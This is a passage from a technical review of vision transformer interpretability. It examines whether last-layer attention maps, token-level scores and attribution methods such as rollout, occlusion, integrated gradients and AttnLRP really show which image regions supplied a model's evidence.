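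Marouani and colleagues also trained CaiT, which comes closer to testing Ma and colleagues' proposal from the start of training. In CaiT, the patch tokens go through their blocks without a class token. The class token joins only for two final layers, where it gathers information from the patch tokens but they never read from it. With DINOv2's training method, CaiT scored 43.5 mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 45.7 for the ordinary ViT and 47.3 for the ViT with separate weights.

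Closing the route therefore doesn't guarantee better patch tokens. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because CaiT's class token has only two layers to collect information, so the patch tokens may have to do more of the global processing themselves.

The benefit of separate weights also depended on training. Separate weights improved segmentation in a Base-sized DeiT III model but didn't help the Large one, whose patch features got worse as training went on. Marouani and colleagues suggest that the features got worse because DeiT III has no loss on individual patch tokens. But such a loss doesn't always prevent the problem, since DINOv3 had one and its patch features still drifted.

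### How training methods differ

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) compared six training methods on the same architecture, ViT-B/16. In the last layers, the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 had only global attention heads. The masked autoencoder and BEiT, which both learn by predicting missing parts of an image, kept a mix of local and global heads.

The team also looked for the layer with the best features for each task, out of 12:

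| Training method | Classifying images | Tracking objects in video | Matching points between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| DINO | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| MoCo v3 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Masked autoencoder | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The classification results use the class token, and the other two tasks use patch tokens. The best layer for tracking was three or four layers before the end in the supervised model and CLIP, and the last layer in DINO. BEiT peaked early on every task, probably because its last layers specialise in filling in missing parts of the image.

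At their best layers, five of the six models had tracking scores between 0.58 and 0.61, while the masked autoencoder reached 0.54. Supervised and CLIP models could therefore produce useful local features, but these features were worse by the last layer. The training objective, like the choice between a class token and GAP, affects what the final patch tokens keep. The models were also trained on different datasets, so the objective may not account for all the differences.

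More recent studies of CLIP also place the problem in its deep layers. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) found that the class token's attention covers the image broadly in layer 6, but that in deeper layers both the class token and the patch tokens shift their attention to a few "proxy tokens". In DINO and Segment Anything, patch tokens attended to related regions at every depth.

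*TraceCLIP* (2026) suggests that local information survives in CLIP but isn't easy to use from the final patch tokens. In an attention step, the class token receives a sum of contributions, one from each patch. These contributions identified regions better and matched their locations more closely than the final patch tokens did. Part of their advantage may come from the training objective, which aligns the class token with text but doesn't require this of the patch tokens. A final patch token could therefore describe its region well and still match the wrong caption.

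The gap also appears in tests that don't use text. The DINOv3 paper reports results for linear segmentation heads trained on several large models, with ADE20K scores of 42.7 mIoU for SigLIP2, 49.5 for DINOv2 and 55.9 for DINOv3. These models differ in size and training data as well as objectives.

### More local tokens can segment worse

Lost locality is not the only thing that makes patch tokens worse for segmentation. Su found that the patch token most similar to the class token was inside a box drawn around the image's main object more often in shallow layers than in deep ones, yet the shallow tokens were much worse for segmentation.

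This measure considers only one patch per image, so it captures a narrow form of locality, but the result makes sense for tokens in general. An early-layer token on a dog's back may describe brown fur accurately, but distinguishing the fur from a brown rug requires information from the rest of the dog. Segmentation requires tokens with enough context to identify their own region, but not so altered by that context that they represent something elsewhere in the image.

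Su also found that giving the head the class token along with each patch token improved segmentation and largely removed the decline in the last layers. Su concludes that the class token holds useful global information that the patch tokens lack.

Another explanation is that the head uses the class token to remove global information. In the model $z_i = u_i + s\,c$, a head with weights $w$ that also receives $c$ can calculate

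$$w \cdot z_i - s\,w \cdot c = w \cdot u_i,$$

which depends only on the patch's own content. Researchers could test this by subtracting the shared part from an image's patch tokens and then training a head without the class token. If the late decline disappeared, the patch tokens would have kept their local content underneath the shared part.

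## What does a late-layer attention map say about image regions?

A late-layer attention map shows how much attention weight one token places on each of the others at one layer. Reading it as a map of the image regions the model relied on requires several assumptions, each of which can be wrong. Some of these maps outline objects well even in a model whose last attention step takes little from the patch tokens.

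### From an attention weight to an image region

The weight $A_{ij}$ is the number by which a head multiplies the value vector of token $j$ before adding it to the result for token $i$. The usual map takes the class token's weights in the last block, often averaged over heads, and displays the 196 weights on patch tokens over the image. If the patch on a dog's ear is bright, it's tempting to say that the model is looking at the ear. That is true only if all of the following hold:

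1. *The token still represents the ear.* A late token can contain information from other patches, and a high-norm token on plain background can hold information about the whole image.
2. *Its value vector is large enough to matter.* A large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing.
3. *The head's output changes the class token.* Other heads may cancel it, or the skip connection may contribute far more.
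4. *The change affects the decision.* The classifier may ignore the directions in which the class token changed.

Value vectors vary a lot in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that in the language model GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have very long value vectors. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, which is twice as long as what a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 adds.

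Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole contribution,

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, v_j W \rVert,$$

where $W$ maps the head's result back to the size of a token. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to special tokens, such as the separators between sentences. By this measure, those tokens contribute little. Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add, and putting the weight on tokens with short value vectors is a way around that.

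The length of a patch's contribution vector still leaves out its direction, and two long contributions can cancel each other if they point in opposite directions. *TraceCLIP* keeps the direction by comparing each patch's whole contribution vector with text.

### Different weights can give the same output

A separate problem is that different attention weights can produce the same head output. Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens when there are more tokens than dimensions in a value vector, and they call such weights non-identifiable.

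For ViT-B/16, let $A$ be a head's 197 by 197 table of weights. Let row $j$ of $T$ be the vector $v_j W$, which is what token $j$ would contribute if it received all the weight. The head's output is then $AT$. Each row of $T$ has 768 numbers, but all the rows come from value vectors with 64 numbers, so $T$ has rank 64 at most. That leaves at least

$$197 - 64 = 133$$

independent directions $\tilde a$ for which $\tilde a T = 0$. Adding one of them to a token's weights changes the weights but not the output.

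The new weights must also sum to one, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero. This extra condition removes at most one direction and leaves at least 132. Finally, no weight may be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. The largest allowed step is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{j:\, \tilde a_j < 0} \frac{a_j}{-\tilde a_j},$$

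at which point one of the weights reaches zero.

Different attention maps can produce the same output. Suppose three patches have the one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give an output of 2, even though the middle patch is the brightest on the first map and the darkest on the second.

#### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that can't affect the output. They project each row of $A$ onto the directions with $\tilde a T = 0$ and subtract the result:

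$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\{\tilde a:\, \tilde a T = 0\}}(A).$$

The part of $A$ that remains is called effective attention. It gives the same output as $A$, and all attention weights that give that output have the same effective attention.

In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, the size of a value vector. For longer texts, their correlation fell as length increased. Raw attention to separator tokens peaked in the middle layers, and raw attention to punctuation peaked sharply in layers 10 to 12. Neither peak appeared in effective attention.

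Effective attention is hard to read as a heatmap, though, because it can be negative and needn't sum to one. In the three-patch example, it is about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights, so the third patch is the brightest even though its original weight was only 0.2 in one set. The projection finds the smallest weights that produce the output, which favours patches with large values. This removes the ambiguity, but the result isn't necessarily closer to what the head did.

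### What the proof does not show

Anyone who runs the model can read the actual attention weights, which follow from the queries and keys, so the proof doesn't make an attention map uncertain. It does undermine the argument that a head's output must have come from attention to a particular patch, because other weights on the same value vectors would have produced the same output.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues did not consider whether the head could ever have computed those other weights. A head gets its weights by applying softmax to a table of scores, each of which compares a query with a key. If queries and keys have 64 dimensions, the table has rank at most 64, however many tokens there are.

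To test how much this matters, the team trained a classifier on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights that left the head's output unchanged. Every set required a score table of rank above 64, so the head couldn't have produced any of them. A random search can't rule out all alternatives. The team concludes that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

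Counting dimensions suggests the same for a single ViT map. The attention weights that sum to one form a 196-dimensional space. With the keys fixed, the class token's 64-dimensional query can produce only a 64-dimensional set of these weights. The weights that give the same output typically form a 132-dimensional set. Since 64 + 132 = 196, the two sets usually meet only at isolated points. A head therefore usually can't change its map gradually without changing its output, though a very different map might still give the same output.

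Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the architecture so that value vectors had as many dimensions as the token vectors, which made the attention weights identifiable for much longer texts. Accuracy on ten text classification datasets didn't fall.

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to repair effective attention with "efficient attention", which removes only directions whose entries sum to zero, so the remaining weights still sum to one. These weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to have proved otherwise. For example, if three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). In their experiments on text, replacing one efficient attention pattern with another changed the model's predictions, so the part of attention that affects a head's output can also affect the final answer.

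Uniqueness is a smaller problem for heatmaps than mixing, because even unique weights would refer to late tokens and not to image patches.

### Following attention back to the image

Attention rollout tries to account for mixing by combining the weights from all layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for language models. They average each layer's weights over the heads to get $A^\ell$, then mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection:

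$$\hat A^\ell = 0.5\,A^\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^L \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1.$$

The map is the class token's row of $R$. Each entry sums the weights of all paths from the class token back to one input patch, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

For example, in the second layer of a two-layer model processing the photograph with the pills, the class token might give the floor token a weight of 0.8. In the first layer, the floor token might give the pill token a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.2. Averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The path through the floor token then gives the pills 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the floor 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The last-layer map would show the 0.8 on the floor but not the weight that reaches the pills through the floor token.

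The equal split between attention and skip connection is an assumption applied to every token in every layer, but Raghu and colleagues found that the balance varies. Errors in the split compound with depth, so the estimate of how much of a token's content comes from its own patch could be badly wrong.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. They then compared this with the class token's attention, using a rank correlation:

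| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Raw attention did well only in the first layer, before tokens have mixed. But on a larger model that classifies the sentiment of a text, neither method worked. Their last-layer correlations with the gradient of the output, another measure of importance, were 0.09 and 0.13.

#### What rollout leaves out

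Rollout ignores value vectors, normalisation and feed-forward steps, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, emphasise. They also studied what happens to $R$ as layers accumulate. If $p_i$ is the rollout map of token $i$, the largest difference between any two tokens' maps is

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \lVert p_i - p_k \rVert_1.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0.05 means that any two maps share at least 95% of their weight. In models that predict a person's age from a table of metabolic measurements, $\kappa$ fell with depth. If it fell as far in a ViT, the class token's map would be nearly the same as any patch token's, and would mostly show which patches receive attention from all tokens.

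Tests on images give mixed results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied rollout to ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Of the 13 methods compared, rollout gave the most stable maps under slight changes to the image. But the brightest point in its map fell inside the box around the object in only 64% of photographs, compared with about 61% for a random point. AttnLRP, the method Han and colleagues used to trace features, scored 83%. Stability is no advantage if a map is stable because it hardly depends on what the image shows. Rollout also gives the same map for every class, because its formula doesn't include the class.

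*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used a deletion test, which removes image regions in the order a map ranks them and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Lower scores are better. For a very small ViT, rollout, which follows the attention weights through all the layers, scored 0.211, while last-layer class-token attention scored 0.367. On another dataset, MVTec, last-layer attention was again the worst, rollout was only somewhat better, and the random-masking method RISE beat both.

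The deletion test and the box test can give different results. A classifier may rely on the background, and a map that correctly shows this would score badly on the box test because it misses the object.

### What a head takes from the original input

*Telling BERT's full story*, by Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, measures how mixing affects individual attention heads. It uses Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient method that Brunner and colleagues had applied to whole tokens. For each head's output at each word, the team calculated the share contributed by each token entering that layer and, separately, the share contributed by each original input token. They used 1,800 examples, each limited to 64 tokens so that the attention weights were identifiable.

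Attention weights accurately reflected the shares of the tokens entering the layer, with an average correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. They were inaccurate for the original input, where the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

In the raw maps, BERT's early heads also attended mostly to earlier words and its late heads mostly to later words. This pattern was absent from the maps traced back to the input. There, the late heads drew about equally on earlier and later words, because the later tokens they attended to had already taken in information about earlier words.

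In BERT, some heads attended almost entirely to separator tokens. These tokens had collected context from the whole text, so the heads were gathering general context. A ViT head that attends to a high-norm token on a blank wall may be doing the same. This explanation isn't settled even for BERT, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that special tokens contribute little to the heads' output.

These gradient-based shares are approximations, and the percentages are for BERT. Attention to late tokens was a poor guide to which inputs a head used, even though most of BERT's last-layer tokens remain identifiable.

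### Does the class token still draw on the patches?

Reading a last-layer map also means assuming that the class token collects its information in the last attention step. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this assumption in DINOv2 and found that it holds in the smaller models but not in the largest.

They began with the four DINOv2 models that have registers: Small, Base, Large and giant, with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In these models, the attention result for the class token has two parts:

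$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j.$$

A heatmap shows only the weights in the first sum. On photographs from the COCO dataset, most of the class token's attention went to patches in the smaller models, and more of it went to registers in the Large and giant models. In the giant model, the split varied widely from image to image, and for some images almost none of the attention went to patches.

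Attention to registers may matter because registers can differ between images, even though their vectors are very similar overall. In the second-to-last layer of the giant model, the average cosine similarity between one register's vectors for different images was 0.9989. But a few enormous entries caused most of this similarity, and the normalisation before attention shrinks them. The differences can lie in the remaining entries.

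#### Limiting the last step to patches or registers

Lappe and Giese then set the class token's last-layer attention weights on registers to zero, which gave an output based on patches alone, and did the reverse to get one based on registers alone. They compared each with the normal output using CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images.

In the Small and Base models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the normal output.

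A classification test supported this result. The team trained a classifier on the normal output, using one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and then gave it the partial outputs of new images. It performed poorly on the patch-only output of the Large and giant models. This test alone doesn't prove that the patches lack class information, since removing the registers could shift the output to where the classifier no longer works. This problem affects CKA less because shifting or rotating all the outputs together doesn't change it.

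For one photograph, the giant model's attention map over the patches looked clean, but the output based on those patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the map showed a part of the calculation whose output had almost nothing in common with the full output.

#### The same separation without registers

These comparisons left out the skip connection, which also carries information into the final class token. Lappe and Giese studied it in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. In the last layer of the three smaller models, the patches and the skip connection both contributed substantially to the class token, while in the giant model the skip connection dominated.

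In the smaller models, the class token changed sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, it was already very similar to its final value one layer earlier, so the last attention step made only small corrections. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also showed that the patch contribution alone no longer represented the output in the larger models.

Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have enough capacity to finish most of the global processing before the last layer. They recommend building future models without registers or a skip connection for the class token, though they haven't tested whether this would reduce accuracy.

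Everything the giant model's registers and class token hold about an image entered through the patches, so the results don't mean that the model ignores image regions. Much of that information left the patch tokens before the last layer, too early for a last-layer map to show the transfer. For Small and Base, the map does describe an important step, but the test treats the patch tokens as a group, so it doesn't show that the token at a bright patch still describes that patch.

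### Maps that do find objects

Despite these problems, attention maps can locate objects well. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, kept the patches that together received 60% of the class token's attention and compared them with outlined objects. DINO's maps overlapped the objects clearly better than those of a supervised ViT, which attended poorly to objects in cluttered scenes.

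Walmer and colleagues repeated this test with six training methods. MoCo v3, the masked autoencoder and BEiT could match DINO. The supervised model and CLIP had much worse maps in their late layers, although their early and middle layers were closer to those of the other models. These scores are for the best head in each layer, which the team chose by comparing the heads with the correct outlines, so a head chosen without the outlines could do worse.

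*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that ViTs use irrelevant background patches as shortcuts for representing the whole image. If so, a map with bright background patches correctly shows which tokens the class token draws on, but the reader would be wrong to conclude that the background contained the evidence.

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* reports that in DINOv2 Large, across 100 photographs, 41.5% of the class token's last-layer attention went to patches on objects and 50.7% to background patches. More than half of the background share went to the few "rogue" tokens that hold global information.

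The same paper turned last-layer maps into outlines by marking every patch with above-average attention as part of the object. It scored them on 4,276 ImageNet photographs:

| Model | Pixels labelled correctly | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 78.3% | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 Large with registers | 72.7% | 52.0 |
| DINOv2 giant | 72.5% | 47.4 |
| DINOv2 giant with registers | 79.9% | 61.4 |

Registers improved the outlines in the giant model but worsened them in the Large model, so adding registers doesn't always make the map more accurate. The giant model with registers had the best outlines of the four, but Lappe and Giese found that in this kind of model, the patch-only output poorly represents the full output.

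Both results can be true because attention weights depend on queries and keys, while the output also depends on values. A patch token's key can mark it as part of the main object, which makes the patch bright in the map, while its value vector adds little to what the class token already holds. The map can therefore help someone find a dog in the image, but it would be poor evidence for why the model answered "dog".

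## When can a per-token score be read as a statement about an image region?

A late token's score describes the image region underneath it only if most of the evidence behind the score came from that region. Suppose that an image has just two patches, A and B, and that its final tokens mix them like this:

| Final token | Share from patch A | Share from patch B | Classifier's weight on the token |
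|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 80% |

A map of the token weights assigns 80% to B, but patch A supplied 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 74% of the evidence. The map therefore misstates how much evidence each patch supplied, even though its token weights are correct.

Token-level attribution stops at the weights in the last column, while input-level attribution also needs the shares. If $c_i$ is the credit of token $i$ and $s_{ip}$ is the share of that token that came from patch $p$, the credit of the patch is

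$$m_p = \sum_i c_i\, s_{ip}.$$

Kim and colleagues build maps for convolutional networks by multiplying each final feature vector's contribution to a class by a map of the pixels that produced the vector, then adding up the results. To find each source's share of a vector $v$, they split $v$ into the parts $\hat v_p$ that came from each source $p$ and compute $\hat v_p \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert^2$. The shares sum to one, though a part that points against $v$ has a negative share.

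In the two-patch example, more than half the credit would belong to patch B only if token B kept more than 60% of its own patch. How much the error matters also depends on the question. If A and B are neighbouring patches on a dog's ear, the map still correctly shows that the evidence came from the ear.

### What the example assumes

The example is linear. It assumes that tokens mix patches in fixed proportions, that the classifier adds up the tokens, and that equal shares of A and B carry equal evidence. In a real ViT, the attention weights depend on the image and the feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so changing patch A can also change how much patch B contributes to a token.

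Without linearity, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a score is 1 when an image contains both pills and a frowning face, and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score to 0, so a removal test gives each 100% of the credit. If either one were enough alone, removing one would leave the score at 1, and the same test would give both 0%.

Shapley values avoid both results by averaging the effect of adding each patch over all possible orders. They give the pills and the face 50% each in both cases. This convention is reasonable, but the scores don't show whether the model needs both objects or only one.

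### Projecting tokens onto classes

The simplest token-level method is the class-head test, which applies the model's classifier to each patch token. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas and colleagues ranked the classes by their scores for token $i$ and computed

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{k_i}{|C|},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of classes ranked above the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. A token scores 1 if the correct class comes first.

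A high score means that the classifier can identify the class from the token, but the evidence may have come from other patches. When Vilas and colleagues removed the background tokens from the input of a ViT-B/32, the share of object tokens with the correct class fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Correct predictions for object tokens therefore often depended on the background. Stopping patch tokens from attending to the class token left the share unchanged, which suggests that the patch tokens got this context from each other.

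The score also doesn't show that the model uses the token. To estimate which tokens matter, the team applied the classifier to the class token after each attention step and computed its loss $\ell$ for the class of interest. They then scored each patch token by

$$g_i = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that the class token gives to token $i$. This measures how quickly the loss would fall if the class token attended to token $i$ a little more. A token can therefore score highly even if the class token currently almost ignores it. Multiplying $g_i$ by $a_i$ would come closer to what the token contributed.

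The team tested these scores, summed over heads and blocks, by removing tokens. When the least important tokens were removed first, ViT-B/32 kept its accuracy, and sometimes improved, with up to 60% of them gone. Removing the most important tokens first lowered accuracy faster than removing tokens at random. Rankings from linear probes didn't predict which tokens mattered.

These tests support using the map to choose which patches to keep. But their results are averaged over many images, so they don't confirm that any one high-scoring patch supplied the evidence.

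### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

A map of SAE activations shows where a feature is present in the tokens. Stevens and colleagues went further and tested whether a model's output depends on a feature. They changed its activation from $f_k$ to $f_k'$ and added back the part of the token that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, which gives

$$z' = z + (f_k' - f_k)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction. The edit leaves everything else in the token alone.

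Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in a CLIP model changed the predicted species from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing the "sand" feature in DINOv2 caused the segmentation head to relabel the sand as ground or water.

These edits are causal evidence that the output depends on the feature. The segmentation result also suggests that the feature is in the right place, because the labels changed where the sand was. But an edit to a late token can't show which pixels produced the feature. Identifying them requires tracing the feature back to the input, as CaFE does, or changing the image.

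### Adding up final tokens: SAP-ViT

Some classifiers make a token map exact by design. *SAP-ViT*, by Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, is a recent example for medical images. It keeps the class token inside the network but classifies from the final patch tokens. A small network gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. The score for class $c$ is then

$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_c^\top z_i,$$

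where $W_c$ and $b_c$ are the classifier's weights and constant term for that class. Each term is exactly what one token adds.

Training also penalises the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$, so that a few tokens carry most of the weight. With 196 tokens, the entropy is 5.3 if all the weights are equal and 1.4 if four tokens share the weight equally. Concentrating the weight makes the map easier to read, but attention can still gather evidence from many patches into those few tokens before the weights are applied.

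Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and add a step that maps tokens back to the input. For each of the highest-weight tokens, another network compares the token's starting and final values to estimate a context vector, which should represent what the token gained from elsewhere. The method then measures the cosine similarity between this vector and every input patch, and adds up the resulting maps.

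The training of this step partly works against its purpose. To make context vectors comparable with patches, one term of the loss is

$$1 - \cos(\text{context vector of token } i,\ \text{starting value of token } i).$$

This term falls as the context vector becomes more similar to the token's own patch. If it reached zero, each token's best match would be its own patch, and the map would mostly mark the same tokens again. Similarity also doesn't show that information moved, because two patches of similar lung tissue would match about equally well even if only one had contributed information.

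The final map also doesn't divide the class score. The method selects tokens by $\alpha_i$, which is the same for every class, so the map is the same whichever class is being explained. The paper describes the mapping as approximate and not causal.

The team compared the model with an ordinary ViT of the same size. They also ran insertion and deletion tests on the maps. The difference between the two scores should be large if a map has found the patches that matter:

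| Dataset | Accuracy, SAP-ViT | Accuracy, ordinary ViT | Insertion minus deletion, SAP-ViT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 99.3% | 97.3% | 0.333 | 0.183 (rollout) |
| COVID chest X-ray | 95.5% | 92.9% | 0.228 | 0.143 (rollout) |
| Pneumonia chest X-ray | 90.9% | 88.8% | 0.130 | 0.248 (LIME) |
| Breast ultrasound | 87.8% | 78.0% | 0.171 | 0.163 (Grad-CAM) |

The design did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the datasets are small, with only 780 images for breast ultrasound, and the gap for pneumonia is about as large as the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the maps did worse on pneumonia because the evidence is spread over more of the image than a few tokens can represent.

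The insertion and deletion scores are harder to interpret because the other methods were used to explain the ordinary ViT, not SAP-ViT. These scores depend on each model's confidence, so part of the difference may come from the models. On the MRI scans, the difference fell to −0.060 without the entropy penalty and to 0.087 without the loss term that favours a token's own patch. The published tests don't include a comparison with the plain map of token weights, so they don't show whether mapping back to the input improves on that map.

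### Preventing the mixing

Another solution is to stop patch tokens from exchanging information. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer, a classifier in which only the class token uses attention. Each patch token passes only through feed-forward steps. The class token skips those steps, so its final value is the sum of what it collected from each patch in each layer. Applying the linear classifier to each part of the sum gives a map whose values add up to the class score.

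This lowered accuracy. The Base model reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard ViT of similar size. Reaching 75.0% still required some mixing of tokens, which the model does by averaging 2 by 2 blocks as it gets deeper. Without this pooling, accuracy was 71.5%.

The map did better in insertion tests than two standard methods applied to the same model, scoring 0.57 on ImageNet against 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout. Still, a patch's contribution to the sum isn't the same as the effect of removing it, because removing a patch changes the softmax weights on all the others.

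It therefore makes sense that SAP-ViT loses no accuracy, because it keeps the mixing and adds up tokens that already contain context. The Hindered Transformer removes most of that context so that its map refers to patches.

### Occlusion

For an ordinary ViT, the most direct input-level method is occlusion, which removes a patch and runs the model again:

$$o_p = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without } p).$$

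Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$. Because the whole model runs again, the result includes information that reached the output through other tokens. In the two-patch example, removing A lowers the score by 74%, even though the classifier gives token A a weight of only 20%.

Testing a model's prediction without a given patch is difficult because painting the patch black creates an image unlike any in training, and the model may react to the black square itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues masked parts of a flatworm photograph, and a ResNet-50 classified the results as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Across many images, masking random patches shifted its predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons.

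A ViT allows a cleaner test because it can process a sequence with some tokens missing. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches and kept the position vectors of the others. Their ViT-S often kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were gone. Dropping tokens also avoids having to choose a mask colour. They tested eight mask colours with LIME, which scores regions by fitting a simple model to many masked images. The ResNet's explanations for different colours were hardly more similar to each other than random ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also recommends dropping tokens for this reason.

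*LibraGrad* (2024) adds two more objections to blacking out patches. A patch that is already black doesn't change, and the model can still use a blacked-out patch's token to store global information. The second objection matters for high-norm tokens on plain background. Blacking out a patch of blank wall removes the wall's appearance but leaves the token available for storage, while dropping the token removes both. A large effect from dropping the token therefore doesn't prove that the model used the wall's appearance. Replacing the wall with a different plain surface would help show whether the effect came from losing the appearance or the storage.

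Occlusion can also miss real evidence when other patches contain the same information. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that masking an important region often barely changed the predictions of modern ViTs. One common measure of whether a map is faithful to the model relies on such masking, and its scores became indistinguishable from noise. Removing patches in groups reduces this problem, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

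### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces sudden removal with a gradual change. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and moves towards the real image $x$ in small steps. At each step, it measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. The credit of pixel $p$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_p = (x_p - x'_p) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_p}\, dt.$$

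The gradient includes the pixel's influence through every layer, so this method also accounts for mixing. The credits add up to the difference between the scores of the real image and the baseline. For the pills and the face, the method gives each 50% of the credit whether the model needs both or only one.

The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_p - x'_p$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black object gets an attribution of zero however much the model relies on it. Gradients in deep ViTs are also noisy, and the model may not process the images along the path normally because they are dimmed versions of the photograph.

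### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation is the layer-by-layer splitting that Han and colleagues used to trace SAE features, applied here to the class score. For a linear step $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{y_j}\, R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$. In the two-patch example, token B has relevance 0.8 and passes back 0.56 to patch A and 0.24 to patch B. Token A passes back 0.18 to patch A and 0.02 to patch B. The totals are 0.74 for patch A and 0.26 for patch B, as expected.

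For attention, which isn't linear, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived separate rules. When a weight multiplies a value, each gets half the relevance. Normalisation passes relevance back unchanged, since a direct linear approximation would lose about 99% of it. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big).$$

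The subtraction reflects the competition between tokens, since raising one attention weight lowers the others.

The team tested maps for a ViT-B/16 by removing the most relevant parts of the image first, then repeating the test with the least relevant parts first. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, so higher is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
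| KernelSHAP, an estimate of Shapley values | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP without the γ-rule | 2.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Random order | 0.01 |

AttnLRP needs about one backward pass through the model, while methods that remove patches need many runs. But the table also shows that scores depend heavily on the rules used. CP-LRP is an older method that treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. Its score more than doubled with the γ-rule, which gives extra influence to positive weights in linear layers to reduce noise. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that choosing γ well is crucial for ViTs.

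A map's numbers also mean different things under different rules. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 29% of the total relevance, while CP-LRP's kept 82%. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing part to a constant term, because softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Even if that accounts for all the relevance, the map doesn't divide the whole score among the patches, so a patch with 10% of the map's relevance needn't have supplied 10% of the score.

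CP-LRP preserves more of the total relevance, but it assigns no relevance to a patch that affects the answer only by changing which other patches receive attention. In *HiLRP*'s comparison on ViT-B, AttnLRP's rule located objects better even though it preserved less relevance.

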